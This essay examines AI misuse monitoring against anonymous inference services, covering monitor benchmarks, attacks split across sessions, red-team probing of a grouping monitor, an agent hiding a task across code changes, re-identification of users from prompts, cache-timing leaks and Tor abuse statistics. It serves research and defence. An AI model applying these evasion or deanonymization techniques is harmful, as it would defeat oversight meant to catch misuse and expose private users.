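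A monitor that can see a complete conversation may still not act in time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. When a harmful task was spread over several steps, the best monitors were good at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones. But all of them were poor at timing the first alarm, which should come after the agent has committed to something harmful and before it has finished. An alarm raised earlier may interrupt innocent work, and one raised after the agent has finished is too late to prevent harm such as data theft.

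### What a user's history adds

The simplest use of linkage is to let a monitor review a user's earlier requests. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much this helps. They needed questions that well-protected models refuse and weak models cannot answer, but that a strong model could answer without its safeguards. GPT-4.1 wrote thousands of candidates, and about 1% passed every filter, leaving 50 questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity.

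The harmful requests in the detection tests came from these refused questions. The harmless ones came from an existing set of questions on similar subjects that leading models almost always answer. Because the subjects are similar, the test is harder than one that compares weapons questions with recipes, and closer to what a provider faces.

The per-request monitor was Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe text. Brown and colleagues measured how often it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. Llama Guard scored 60%, and 76% after extra training on examples of this kind of misuse.

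They then had the monitor store up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, drawn from histories of 10 to 400 requests, and a model judged the user on all of them together. Storing the latest requests instead would have worked less well, because a busy user's ordinary questions soon replace the older ones. With the retrained Llama Guard as judge, the score rose only from 76% to 79%. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 71% to 86%. A history therefore seems to be much more useful when the model reading it can work out how the requests are related.

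A user's history made a bigger difference when harmful requests were rare. In one test, one in 400 of a harmful user's requests was harmful, and the monitors had to catch 90% of the misuse. About 0.4% of the per-request monitor's alarms were correct, compared with 18% for the monitor with memory. The comparison is imperfect because the first figure counts requests and the second counts users. An investigator could use the second list, although more than four in five of the users on it would be innocent.

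These gains depend on the provider being able to trace all of a user's requests to one stable account. Brown and colleagues accept that a determined person could switch accounts, but note that frequent switching may itself look unusual. On an unlinkable service, every session would start without a history.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested the value of linkage more directly by judging the same data with and without user IDs. Their monitor reads the model's answers, not the user's requests. A model checks each session against an expert-written list and ticks the items the session produced, such as a phishing template or a password-capturing form. The monitor combines the ticks from all of a user's sessions and raises an alarm when they cover enough of the list for some type of attack. Harmless sessions and repeats add no new ticks, so they do not dilute the evidence.

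A monitor that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, while Magnet, which links sessions, caught 75.0%. Of the per-session monitor's alarms, 96.2% were correct, and Magnet's published scores imply about 95% for its own. Linkage therefore revealed many more attacks in this test with almost no increase in the share of false alarms, but the test covered only phishing and incendiary devices and contained far more misuse than real traffic does. Magnet is also limited to attacks that an expert has already broken down into a list.

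A checklist of this kind is useless unless the monitor can tell which sessions belong to the same user. If it combined the ticks from a million unconnected users, every checklist would soon be complete, even if none of the users was an attacker. Isak and Dressman suggest that providers could link sessions across a person's accounts using payment details, device fingerprints, login tokens or network addresses. Unlinkable inference is meant to hide all of these from the provider.

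Giving a monitor more history does not always help it detect misuse. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over a series of code changes. Monitors that simply received more history missed the task, and only one that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

### Grouping requests by meaning

A provider can also group requests by subject, regardless of who sent them. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin et al.) does this in batches. It turns a short description of each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Regrouping all the conversations whenever a request arrived would be too slow and expensive for live traffic.

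The monitor that Brown and colleagues published in May 2026 avoids this by comparing each new request with the averages of existing groups:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request, with the conversation so far, and scores it for suspicion from 0 to 1.
2. Software turns the conversation into an embedding.
3. If the embedding is close enough to the average of an existing group, the conversation joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new one.
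4. Each group keeps its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates, and the software adds up the highest scores.
5. If the total passes a threshold, or the new request is suspicious enough by itself, a second model reads it alongside the worst earlier conversations in the group. That model then allows or refuses the request.

Suppose a provider refuses any request that scores 0.8, and three sessions about the same company's network score 0.4 each. An ordinary monitor would allow all three. If the threshold for a group is 1, the third session brings the total to 1.2, and the second model examines them together. Few requests reach the second model, so about 99% of traffic moves almost as fast as with an ordinary monitor.

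To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues hid hacking campaigns in harmless traffic from programming and web-browsing tasks. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. Recall is the share of campaigns caught, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused a request.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
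|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | With groups | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Without memory | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | With groups | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Without memory | 55% | 1.47% |

The monitor with groups performed much better when there was less harmless traffic to search. Brown and colleagues say that its advantage over an ordinary monitor also narrows as harmless traffic grows, although the table shows gains of similar size. The difference between the two monitors is clearer at higher recall. To catch 85% of campaigns in the larger body of traffic, the monitor with groups wrongly refused something in 4.30% of harmless conversations, compared with 9.01% for the ordinary monitor.

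Six testers then spent two months trying to get past the monitor, with full access to its scores and groups. They found that related requests sometimes landed in neighbouring groups, and that ambiguous old conversations stayed in memory and caused false alarms. The final version checks several nearby groups and uses stricter criteria for keeping conversations. The testers also found that grouping unexpectedly helped to catch people who try to trick a model into breaking its rules, because they tend to reuse versions of the same trick, even after changing accounts. Brown and colleagues still say that someone who works hard enough at disguise can hide evidence and complete part of a task.

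### Whether grouping works on anonymous traffic

The 2026 monitor doesn't use accounts to form its groups, so a provider could run it on anonymous traffic, though the results would be harder to interpret. The second model is instructed to treat related evidence from several sessions as much stronger than repetition within one, but on an unlinkable service, five related sessions might all come from one person.

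Without linked accounts, many people asking about the same thing for an innocent reason can look like misuse. After news of a serious software flaw, thousands of defenders might ask about it on the same day, and each session would make the others look more suspicious. With accounts, a provider could see that the questions came from long-standing customers at different companies. The harmless traffic in the test was mostly ordinary programming and browsing, so the published false positive rate does not cover cases like this.

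In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a monitor for completely anonymous traffic, with no accounts, session labels or network addresses. They built a collection of 3.62 million requests, which included pieces of more than 8,600 harmful projects. The pieces of one project may have little subject matter in common, so an ordinary embedding would place them far apart. Sun and colleagues therefore trained an embedding model to place them close together and keep harmless requests at a distance. A second, ordinary embedding model detects near-copies of earlier requests, and the monitor repeats its earlier decision for them, which stops popular harmless questions from triggering alarms.

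TwinGate blocked at least one request in over 76% of the harmful projects, while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In one test, the first block came at request 2.65 on average, so the sender had already received one or two answers. These results are the best evidence so far that a provider can detect distributed misuse without linked accounts.

The test was easier than real traffic because its harmless requests came from general collections, such as programming exercises and everyday chats, while its harmful projects came from standard safety tests. In real traffic, a provider also has to tell an attacker from a specialist who needs the same information for legitimate work. Its ability to do this is limited. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that a monitor that sees only unlinkable requests cannot protect dependably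 while wrongly refusing few requests, unless it has something more, such as reliable linkage, a way to make new identities harder to get, or control over how people use the answers.

Memory is another constraint. One of TwinGate's graphics processors can hold about 6 million earlier requests, or about an hour of traffic at the system's top speed of 1,700 requests a second. Sun and colleagues could store a quarter as many requests with little loss by merging similar ones, and a large provider could buy more hardware. But to connect work that lasts several weeks, as in Anthropic's bird flu case, a provider would need to keep everyone's requests in memory for that long.

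Sun and colleagues acknowledge that storing such data indefinitely would violate privacy principles. The memory also undermines the purpose of an unlinkable service, because a system that links an attacker's scattered requests might also link a patient's questions about a rare disease.

### A million conversations

Misuse is much rarer in real traffic than in most tests. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson argued that when attacks are rare, the false alarm rate limits the performance of software that detects break-ins.

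Suppose a provider handles a million harmless conversations and 100 harmful campaigns, and the 2026 monitor performs as it did with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one:

- It wrongly refuses something in 1,000,000 × 1.47% = 14,700 harmless conversations.
- It catches 100 × 65.8%, or about 66 campaigns.
- An ordinary monitor with the same number of false alarms catches 55.

Grouping by meaning finds 11 more campaigns without adding false alarms, but it still produces more than 220 false alarms for every campaign caught. The provider would need a false positive rate of about 0.0066% to reduce that to one false alarm per campaign caught.

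A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of the 14,700 false alarms would need about 1,225 hours, or roughly 31 working weeks. The provider could let the software refuse requests without review, as in the test, but it would then wrongly refuse thousands of people.

The calculation probably overstates the monitor's performance. If each campaign consisted of ten conversations, there would be 1,000 harmless conversations for every harmful one, ten times as many as in the test. Recall fell when Brown and colleagues increased the harmless traffic from ten to 100 times the harmful traffic, and it might fall further at 1,000 times.

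TwinGate's error rate is lower, but it is measured per request rather than per conversation. At 0.2%, a million requests would produce 2,000 false alarms. A million conversations would produce 20,000 if each contained ten requests.

Some monitors perform poorly even when misbehaviour is fairly common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict that a model is about to act unethically, and its calculations assume this happens in 8% of cases. In the benchmark, a monitor counts as informative if it catches at least three quarters of these cases and at least 70% of its alarms are correct. None of the models tested met both conditions.

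Linked accounts can help a provider reduce false alarms. Suppose the million harmless conversations came from 100,000 people who had ten each, and the provider investigated only accounts with at least three flagged conversations. About 35 innocent accounts would qualify if mistakes fell at random, but they would not, so the real number would be higher. The rule would also miss a campaign whose conversations were never flagged. Still, reviewers could read each account's history before deciding, whereas a reviewer of anonymous traffic has only the flagged conversation and others that resemble it.

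### What a provider could do without an account to ban

In these tests, a campaign counts as caught if one of its requests is refused. But without an account to ban, the provider could not stop the sender from starting another session.

The provider would still have a record of the grouped requests, so it would review later requests on the same project more closely, even if they arrived with new tokens and it did not know who sent them. This might hinder an offender who had to return to the same target many times. It would do less against someone who had nearly finished, since the provider could not withdraw the answers already given.

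Prompts can also identify victims. If a group of sessions contains the name of a company and details of its network, the provider can warn the company without knowing who is attacking it. The provider could also restrict further answers on the subject to verified users, or to people with a credential it can block.

This kind of detection could also block other people who ask about the same subject. TwinGate can block a request because of one sufficiently similar earlier request, so an engineer might be refused an answer because of what a stranger asked. When Sun and colleagues required three similar requests, recall fell from 77% to 51%. A provider with accounts can restrict only the offender.

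### Where linkage matters most

Linking requests to an account helps detection least when a request is harmful in itself, but the provider still needs the link to remove the user who sent the request.

Misuse that does harm through its scale can also leave traces in the text, as it did in the influence operations that reused the same instructions. Accounts help to show whether the repeated text comes from one operator or from many people using a popular template, but this matters more for punishing the right person than for noticing the activity. Grouping similar conversations would work less well on the dating apps, because their conversations resembled ordinary role-play.

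When the harm depends on who is asking, a longer history is only of limited help, as Anthropic's biology cases showed. The provider would learn more from identity checks for the most sensitive work.

The user can also be the victim of harm. Isak and Dressman suggest that a monitor could look for a delusion or personal crisis that grows over weeks and is invisible in any one conversation. Grouping conversations by meaning cannot replace an account here, because it would mix one person's conversations with those of strangers who have similar troubles. Whether a provider should watch for this is a separate question, and some people may want an anonymous service precisely so that the provider can't.

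Linkage matters most when separate requests add up to something harmful, especially if the work is slow, the requests concern different subjects, and many innocent people make each of them. Slow work can continue past the period a monitor remembers, the monitor puts requests on different subjects into different groups, and innocent requests cause false alarms. Hacking campaigns may be easier to reassemble, since their tasks often share a target or a piece of software. Biological research and the purchase of restricted goods may have fewer such features in common. Providers have the least evidence about the case that worries them most, a months-long biology project hidden among the anonymous questions of thousands of real biologists, because none of these tests included one.

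## Whether prompts and timing identify anonymous users

The tests of monitoring without accounts assumed that a provider cannot tell which sessions came from the same person. But the provider can read the prompts, and people often return to the same subjects in the same style. It might therefore work out who wrote an anonymous session, or that two sessions have the same author. Researchers call this re-identification.

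If prompts and timing can reliably identify anonymous users, unlinkable inference protects users less than its advocates promise. The provider also loses less of its ability to detect misuse, because a monitor could rebuild some of the user histories that the service was meant to break up.

### Recognising a returning user

In September 2026, Pham and colleagues published the first test of this on real conversations with AI models. They used more than 175,000 conversations from more than 25,000 users. Nearly all came from WildChat, a set of ordinary chats with OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025. About 4,000 came from SWE-Chat, in which 146 programmers worked with AI coding agents, mostly Claude Code.

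The test imitates a provider whose customers switch to an anonymous service:

1. Pham and colleagues sorted each collection by date. They treated the latest quarter as anonymous and the rest as history that the provider had already tied to named accounts.
2. They removed obvious clues. From the programmers' prompts, for example, they deleted usernames, project names, file paths and web addresses.
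3. Software turned each conversation into an embedding.
4. In the simplest version of the attack, the software found the known conversation closest to each anonymous one and named its owner. If no match was convincing enough, it gave no name.

Some of the anonymous users had no earlier history, so the software should not have matched them to any account. The false acceptance rate is the share of these users that it matched to somebody else's account. The table gives the results when that rate was 10%, along with scores for a second test, of grouping conversations by author without naming anyone.

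| | Programmers | Chat users |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous users with a known history | About 30 | About 500–1,500 |
| Recognised in at least one conversation | 50–75% | Up to about 10% |
| Recognised by random guessing | 5% at most | 1% at most |
| Score for grouping by author | About 0.45–0.6 | About 0.4–0.5 |

The software was usually worse at recognizing authors when their known history was older. More history did not always help, because it added more people who could be the author. Longer conversations were generally easier to match. In one case, the software linked two chats five months apart, among more than 40,000 candidates.

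### One conversation is enough to count

The recognition figures count a user as recognised once the software correctly matches one of their conversations, so they are higher than the success rate for each conversation. Suppose a provider had a 5% chance of recognising a person in each anonymous conversation, independent of the others. Over 20 conversations, it would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of recognising that person at least once.

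The same rule raises the false acceptance rate. A stranger with 20 conversations has 20 chances to be mistaken for someone else, so a rate of 10% per user could come from an error in only about one conversation in 200.

This is a sensible way to measure the risk to privacy, because a single recognised conversation may be enough to harm a dissident. It is much less useful for measuring how well a provider can monitor for misuse. A provider that recognises one of a user's 20 sessions has not linked the other 19 to that user, and it needs to link several to notice a project split into harmless-looking parts.

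### Grouping sessions without a name

The grouping scores are more relevant to a monitor. For each conversation, Pham and colleagues measured how much of its group came from the same author and how much of that author's work was in the group. They averaged each measure over all conversations and combined the two averages into one score, which reaches 1 only if every group is perfect. Simple baselines, such as shuffling the groups at random, scored 0.1–0.3.

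Suppose someone wrote ten conversations, and the software grouped five of them with three by strangers. Five of the eight conversations in the group are theirs (0.625), and the group contains half of the conversations they wrote (0.5). The combined score for these five conversations is 0.56, near the top of the published range. An investigator who opened this group would miss half of the suspect's conversations and read three from other people.

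That could be good enough to prompt a closer look, but not to treat the group as one person's history. Monitors that group requests by meaning have some of the same information, so a provider that already runs one might gain little from adding a second system.

Defenders outside the AI company can also link conversations by their text. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method for telling whether two conversations came from AI agents running on the same hidden instructions. In conversations that decoys held with scammers, the method ranked a matching pair above a non-matching pair about 87% of the time. A dating site might use a similar method to connect fake profiles run by one studio, without the AI provider's account records.

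### How far to trust the benchmark

The result for programmers comes from about 30 people, so a few unusual ones could change it considerably. Programmers may also be easier to identify than other users, because someone who spends months on one piece of software will keep describing the same problems even after a researcher deletes the software's name.

The chat users' identities are less certain. WildChat has no accounts, so Pham and colleagues attributed conversations to the same person if they shared a hashed IP address and two browser settings. Someone who moved to a new network would count as a new person, and a correct link between their old and new chats would count as a mistake. Pham and colleagues argue that splitting people like this can only lower the measured success. But two coworkers with the same browser settings could also share an office IP address, and a match between their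 chats would count as a success.

The attack was fairly simple, and a determined provider could have more data, including images and much longer histories. Pham and colleagues also tried using language models to choose among the most likely matches, but this did not improve results in preliminary tests.

### Finding a name on the open web

Language models did help identify pseudonymous users of a public forum in one study. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) began with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each user and let it search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and mostly gave no answer for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right.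 Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person among about 89,000 Hacker News users. They had a language model summarise each person and used embeddings to find the 100 most similar accounts. One model then chose the most likely account, and a stronger one checked the choice and gave a confidence score. At 99% precision, this method found 45.1% of the people, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. A larger pool gave little extra protection, since the share found at 90% precision fell only from 68.3% to 55.2% as the pool grew from 1,000 users to 89,000.

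These people were easier to find than most because they had publicly linked their two identities, which gave them little reason to be careful, and each had left a whole history of comments. Unlinkable inference prevents a provider from collecting such a history. Half of the WildChat conversations contained no more than about 45 words from the user.

Another test by Lermen and colleagues suggests how much that matters. They tried to match people across Reddit's film forums using only the films those people discussed. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

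Still, one conversation can be enough to identify someone. Lermen and colleagues also tried their agent on partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had conducted with scientists using an AI interviewer. Of 33 scientists who had described their past research, the agent appeared to name nine correctly and two wrongly, though nobody could fully verify the matches.

Models can also identify a writer from ordinary prose. In *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (2026), the blogger Jeff Kaufman describes giving Claude Opus 4.7 two paragraphs from unpublished posts and one from an email. It named him each time, as did models from OpenAI and Google. But Kaufman has published a great deal for the models to learn from, and none of them identified him from four essay drafts he wrote in 2003.

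At $1–$4 an attempt, investigating every anonymous session would be too expensive for a provider to justify. But trying to identify the users behind 10,000 sessions flagged by its classifiers would cost only $10,000–$40,000. A government trying to identify its critics could also afford this.

### Rewriting the prompts

Users can try to disguise their text before sending it. Pham and colleagues tested several tools and had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how much of each conversation's meaning survived:

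- The Open Anonymity Project's scrubber replaces names, places and projects with placeholders and removes habits such as emoji and unusual capitals. It scored about 4.8.
- StyleRemix rewrites every prompt in the same formal style. It scored 4.5 on the programmers' conversations and about 4.2 on ordinary chats.
- DP-MLM replaces words at random, with a mathematical limit on what the result reveals. At the setting tested, it scored 1.6 and made the conversations unintelligible.
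- PromptEmbad, which Pham and colleagues designed, adds a message meant to make the embedding software treat the conversation as one about an unrelated subject, such as beekeeping. It leaves the original text alone, so it scored 5.

None of the tools meaningfully reduced the share of users whom the software recognised. Even after DP-MLM ruined the programmers' conversations, the software recognised roughly 40–50% of them. By this measure, a tool has to disguise every one of a user's conversations to protect them, and changing a conversation's style doesn't change its subject. PromptEmbad disrupted grouping the most, but a provider that knew about the message it adds could look for it.

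### Response length, timing and caches

Providers can also measure features of a request other than its text. A former machine-learning engineer commenting on Crapis and Buterin's payment proposal listed several, including the length of the answer, the delay before its first word and the time it takes to finish. The commenter argued that software could use these to sort many anonymous requests by user, but offered no test on AI traffic.

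The proposed remedy is to use the standard sizes that the same commenter recommended for preventing false refunds, at an estimated extra cost of 20–40%. A user would choose an answer limit of, say, 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and a similar limit for the prompt. The provider would charge a flat price for each combination and pad the answers. With four sizes of each, there would be 16 categories, and all requests in a category would look the same on the bill.

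Padding would do little against a provider that can read the text, because the provider could count the words. It is more useful when confidential computing hides the text from the provider, or when the concern is an outsider watching the network.

The time of day is harder to dismiss because it gives a provider information that the text may not. Ellis and Lin (2026) found in *Access Granted, Privacy Lost* that even sparse signals, such as logins and sent messages, can identify people once someone links the signals over time. One-time tokens prevent that direct linking. But if a provider had already grouped some sessions by their text, it could check whether the session times matched a named customer's habits. A relay could hide the times by holding requests and releasing them in batches, though this would slow the chat.

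Caching creates a different kind of leak, through response times. To save work, providers store a model's intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt. If another prompt begins with exactly the same text, the model can reuse those results and start its answer sooner. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) found that the wait for the first token fell to 22% of normal when two prompts shared their first 2,119 tokens, and to 37% when they shared their first 1,447.

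Another customer can exploit this by sending guesses and timing the replies. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, give the example of a support service whose stored prompts include customers' names. An attacker tries one name after another, and a fast reply suggests a correct guess. The time difference is easiest to measure when the model is large and the prompts share a long beginning, and it almost disappears when the servers are busy.

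The provider learns little from its cache beyond what it could learn by reading the prompts. A shared beginning is also weak evidence that two prompts came from the same user. Pennas and colleagues cite research in which requests from the same user shared a beginning in 9–60% of cases, but requests from different users did so in up to 30%.

Anonymous users may be more exposed to each other. A common defence is to give each user a separate cache, but a provider that sees only a relay's account cannot tell the relay's users apart. It could give each session its own cache instead, but this would slow replies. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that isolation-based defences raised the typical wait for a first token by about 45% on a medium-sized model. Delaying all cached replies to match uncached ones would lose the time that caching saves, which can be as much as 73%.

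Yan and Zhang's system delays replies only after many different guesses have followed the same sensitive beginning. It counts guesses by their text, not by account, so it could also work on an unlinkable service.

### Advertising, bans and police reports

A provider that can guess who wrote an anonymous session still has to decide what to do with the guess. The number of wrong names depends heavily on how many anonymous users have a named account to match. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this, which in simpler notation is:

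precision = p·t / (p·t + p·m + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the share of anonymous users who have a known account. The provider names a share t of these users correctly and a share m wrongly. It also assigns somebody's name to a share f of the users without a known account.

Suppose 1,000 people use an anonymous service and 200 of them also have named accounts. At the benchmark's rates for chat users, the provider would correctly name up to 20 of the 200 and wrongly match 80 of the other 800, so at most one name in five would be right. If it could recognise 60% of the 200, as it might with programmers, it would name 120 correctly and 80 wrongly.

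An advertiser might accept either result, because most people would ignore a badly aimed advert and the advertiser would still reach some of the right people. A ban or a police report based on the same match could do much more harm to an innocent person.

Stricter thresholds reduce false matches, but the provider then recognises fewer people. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one person in 10,000 had a match to find, their method could still identify about 9% of the people who had one at 90% precision, meaning that one name in ten would be wrong. At 99% precision, about ten of every 1,000 people a provider reported would be innocent.

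Some people would probably be misidentified more often than others. Embeddings match subjects as well as style, so an anonymous session about altering a virus would tend to resemble the sessions of virologists with named accounts. An offender could also frame someone by imitating their style. Kaufman suggests, partly as a joke, that people who want to stay anonymous ask a model to rewrite their text in the style of the journalist Kelsey Piper. If someone planning a crime did this, Piper could become a suspect.

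A match could still give investigators a lead. A commenter on Bruce Schneier's blog post *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (2026) writes that a likely match could not prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but might one day persuade a judge to allow a search. Similarly, a provider could open the matched account's history to look for confirmation.

Text matching alone is too weak a basis for banning or reporting anyone. Using it to refuse a request or examine a group of sessions is easier to defend, because neither requires knowing who the user is. A credible threat to someone's life is the hardest case, because an uncertain identification may be the only one available. The provider would at least have to tell the police how uncertain it was.

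### Payment and text as separate layers

As defenders of Crapis and Buterin's protocol point out, hiding the payer and hiding the text are separate layers, and neither is enough alone.

The benchmark partly supports this defence. The software failed to recognise about nine in ten chat users with a known history, whereas ordinary accounts would have identified all of them. When the payer is hidden, identifying a user means making a guess that takes effort and may be wrong. Hiding the payer protected the programmers much less, because the software still recognised at least half of them.

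Users may find it hard to tell which group they belong to, because people are poor judges of what their writing reveals. When the people Wang and Feamster surveyed rewrote texts to hide personal details, they usually failed. A provider could promise never to re-identify anonymous users, but users would have no way to check whether it kept that promise.

### A local model as a filter

A more ambitious proposal is to send the provider less text. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), Buterin describes a model on the user's own computer that would handle every task first and consult a remote model only when necessary, similar to the "secretary" that Liu proposed on The Brave Technologist. Buterin would combine this with anonymous payment, protected hardware and a mixnet, a network that shuffles many users' messages together to hide where each came from.

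A local filter of this kind goes further than the scrubbers that Pham and colleagues tested, which keep the user's request and disguise its details. If someone with a rare disease is planning a holiday, a scrubber might replace their name and home town but leave the disease, the dates and the travel plans together. A local model could withhold all these details and send only a question about how travel insurers usually treat existing illnesses. The provider would then have much less to match, although the benchmark did not test such a filter.

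Buterin already runs a model with 35 billion parameters on a high-end laptop and finds it good enough for summaries, translation and simple programs. Biderman and colleagues report that splitting work between small local models and a cloud model can cut the cloud cost to between a fifth and a thirtieth of the usual amount, with little loss of quality.

However, Buterin's laptop model failed at a difficult piece of cryptographic code, which Claude then wrote at the first attempt. Buterin names programming as a main example of work that still needs a remote model, and a remote model often has to see much of a program to fix it. Programmers were also the easiest people to recognise in the benchmark. The filter may therefore give programmers the least protection, even though they need it most.

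A good filter would also make monitoring harder, because the details it removes, such as the user's employer and the purpose of the work, often show a monitor that a request is dangerous. A local model that can divide a private task into small, anonymous questions could divide a forbidden project the same way if its owner had removed its safeguards.

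## What Tor and anonymous payments have shown

Both sides of the debate over unlinkable inference cite two technologies that predate chatbots: Tor, which hides where internet traffic comes from, and digital money that hides who is paying. Advocates point to the dissidents and ordinary people these tools protect, while opponents point to drug markets, stolen funds and child abuse websites.

### How Tor works

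When someone opens a website through Tor, the Tor software picks three of the network's several thousand volunteer-run servers, called relays, and encrypts the request in three layers. Each relay removes one layer, which reveals only where to send the request next. The first relay has the user's address but not the website's, and the last, called the exit relay, has the website's address but not the user's. The request reaches the website from the exit relay's address, which many other people are using at the same time.

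Tor can also hide the location of a website. People can reach these hidden services, also called onion services, only through Tor.

Tor had about 2 million daily users in 2016, according to *Traffic Studies Reveal Complex Picture of Tor's Role on 'Dark Web'* (Lemos, 2016). *User Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Untraceability in Messaging Platforms* (Griggio, Nelson et al., 2025) gives the same estimate for 2024 and notes that most other systems of this kind never gained any users. So few people have used strong anonymity, even when it is free.

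### Who visits hidden services

In *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network* (2020), Eric Jardine, Andrew Lindner and Gareth Owenson tried to measure how many people use Tor for harmful purposes. They collected data from relays at the entrance to the network, where they could estimate which countries users came from and whether they were visiting hidden services or the ordinary web. They treated visits to hidden services as a rough sign of harmful use.

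On an average day, about 6.7% of Tor users in an average country visited hidden services. The share was 7.8% in countries that the research group Freedom House rates as free and 4.8% in those it rates as not free. Jardine and his co-authors concluded that Tor's harms fall more heavily on free countries, while people under repressive governments get more of the benefit.

The Tor Project, the non-profit that develops Tor, objected to treating all hidden services as illicit. Facebook, the BBC and The New York Times run hidden services so that people can reach them despite censorship. Lindner replied in *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?* that some hidden services are harmless but most visits go to content that is bad for society. Other research supports this. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* cites a 2013 survey in which 206 of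 1,171 hidden services shared child sexual abuse material, and later measurements in which such sites were the most visited.

The 6.7% figure is still a poor estimate of the share of Tor users who do harm. It leaves out people who use Tor to attack ordinary websites. It also averages over countries, so Liechtenstein counts as much as the United States. Lindner found that several small, free countries had unusually high shares. The comparison between free and unfree countries is more useful, since the same errors probably affect both groups.

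That comparison applies only partly to AI. Many of the people who most need Tor live in China, Russia and Iran, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models. An unlinkable service could give those people access by hiding their location, but it would also let in the military institutes and propaganda groups that the companies are trying to keep out.

### Cloudflare's 94%

Website operators have a different view of Tor, because they see requests and cannot count the people behind them. The most quoted figure about Tor abuse comes from *The Trouble with Tor*, published in March 2016 by Matthew Prince, head of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attack. Prince wrote that 94% of the requests Cloudflare's customers received through Tor were malicious, by which he meant automated requests intended to harm the customers, for example by posting spam, guessing passwords or searching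 for security flaws.

The Tor Project replied in *The Trouble with CloudFlare* that the figure was unlikely. It suspected Cloudflare of counting all traffic from any address that had ever sent spam. Prince denied this and told Lemos that Cloudflare used several methods to recognise bots, including web content that only a bot would see. But he gave few details, so outsiders could not check the figure.

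Other companies measured different things and got very different answers:

| Company | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Automated requests through Tor meant to harm customers' websites | 94% |
| Distil Networks | Requests through Tor and other proxies that broke its rules for legitimate traffic | 48% |
| Akamai | Requests from Tor exit relays that tried to exploit a flaw in a web application | 0.3% |

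Akamai's figure is low because it defines attacks narrowly. In *Characterizing the Nature and Dynamics of Tor Exit Blocking*, Singh, Nithyanand and colleagues (2017) report that by Akamai's count a request from Tor was still about 30 times as likely to be an attack as one from elsewhere. Distil's 48% is less alarming than it looks, because 38% of its non-Tor requests also broke the rules.

Even if Cloudflare counted correctly, most Tor users could be harmless. Suppose 999 people send 100 requests each and one person runs a bot that sends 1.6 million. About 94% of the requests are then malicious, although 99.9% of the users are harmless. Prince made the same point when he told Lemos that "a very small universe of bad actors" caused the problem.

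A similar statistic about an anonymous AI service would need the same care. If a provider reported that half the prompts from a relay broke its rules, the cause might be one customer with a script, and nobody could check this on an unlinkable service.

### Why a few abusers get everyone blocked

Websites commonly judge visitors by the reputation of their network address. Prince gives the example of a coffee shop full of hackers, whose Wi-Fi address would have a bad reputation. Cloudflare can make an exception for a coffee shop customer whose browser has behaved well on other websites, but Tor Browser deliberately prevents websites from recognising it. A Tor user's only reputation is therefore the one shared by everyone on the same exit relay.

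One abuser can damage a Tor exit address's reputation for a long time. In a study cited by the Tor Project, it typically took 30 days for traffic from an exit address to get it blocked by Cloudflare, and the block lasted until the study ended. Singh and colleagues found that 88% of Tor relays were on at least one commercial blacklist. Most of these lists reacted to abuse, but 7% added relays soon after the relays appeared, before they could have done much harm.

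Tor relay operators could do little to keep their relays off blacklists. Singh and colleagues ran ten exit relays and gave some of them stricter rules about which kinds of traffic to carry. The strict relays were blacklisted just as often, because they still carried web traffic, which contained most of the abuse.

Researchers have measured the effect on users three times:

- Khattak, Fifield and colleagues, in *Do You See What I See?* (2016), found that at least 3.67% of the 1,000 most popular websites blocked Tor users from their home pages. Some had decided to block Tor, while others had automated defences that reacted to a stranger on the same exit relay.
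- Singh and colleagues used software that behaved more like a real browser and also counted CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. They found discrimination in about 20% of visits to the front pages of the top 500 websites.
- In about 2021, Pingle and Roos, in *Measuring accessibility of popular websites while using Tor*, found it on 25.8% of the top 1,000 home pages, and on 31.7% of the websites when they also tried three inner pages of each.

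Part of the reported increase in blocking comes from better measurement, so it is unclear how much worse the problem became, but there is no sign that it went away.

Blocking also cost the websites money. Akamai found that visitors from Tor were about as likely to buy something as anyone else, yet Pingle and Roos found that shopping and finance websites were among the most likely to block them. Prince found that far more of Cloudflare's customers had blocked Tor addresses by hand than had allowed them. Shop owners see the attacks but not the sales they lose by blocking Tor. The company that maintains a blacklist has even less reason to care, because it does not answer to the people the list shuts out, as *The Forgotten Preconditions for a Well-Functioning Internet* (2021) argues.

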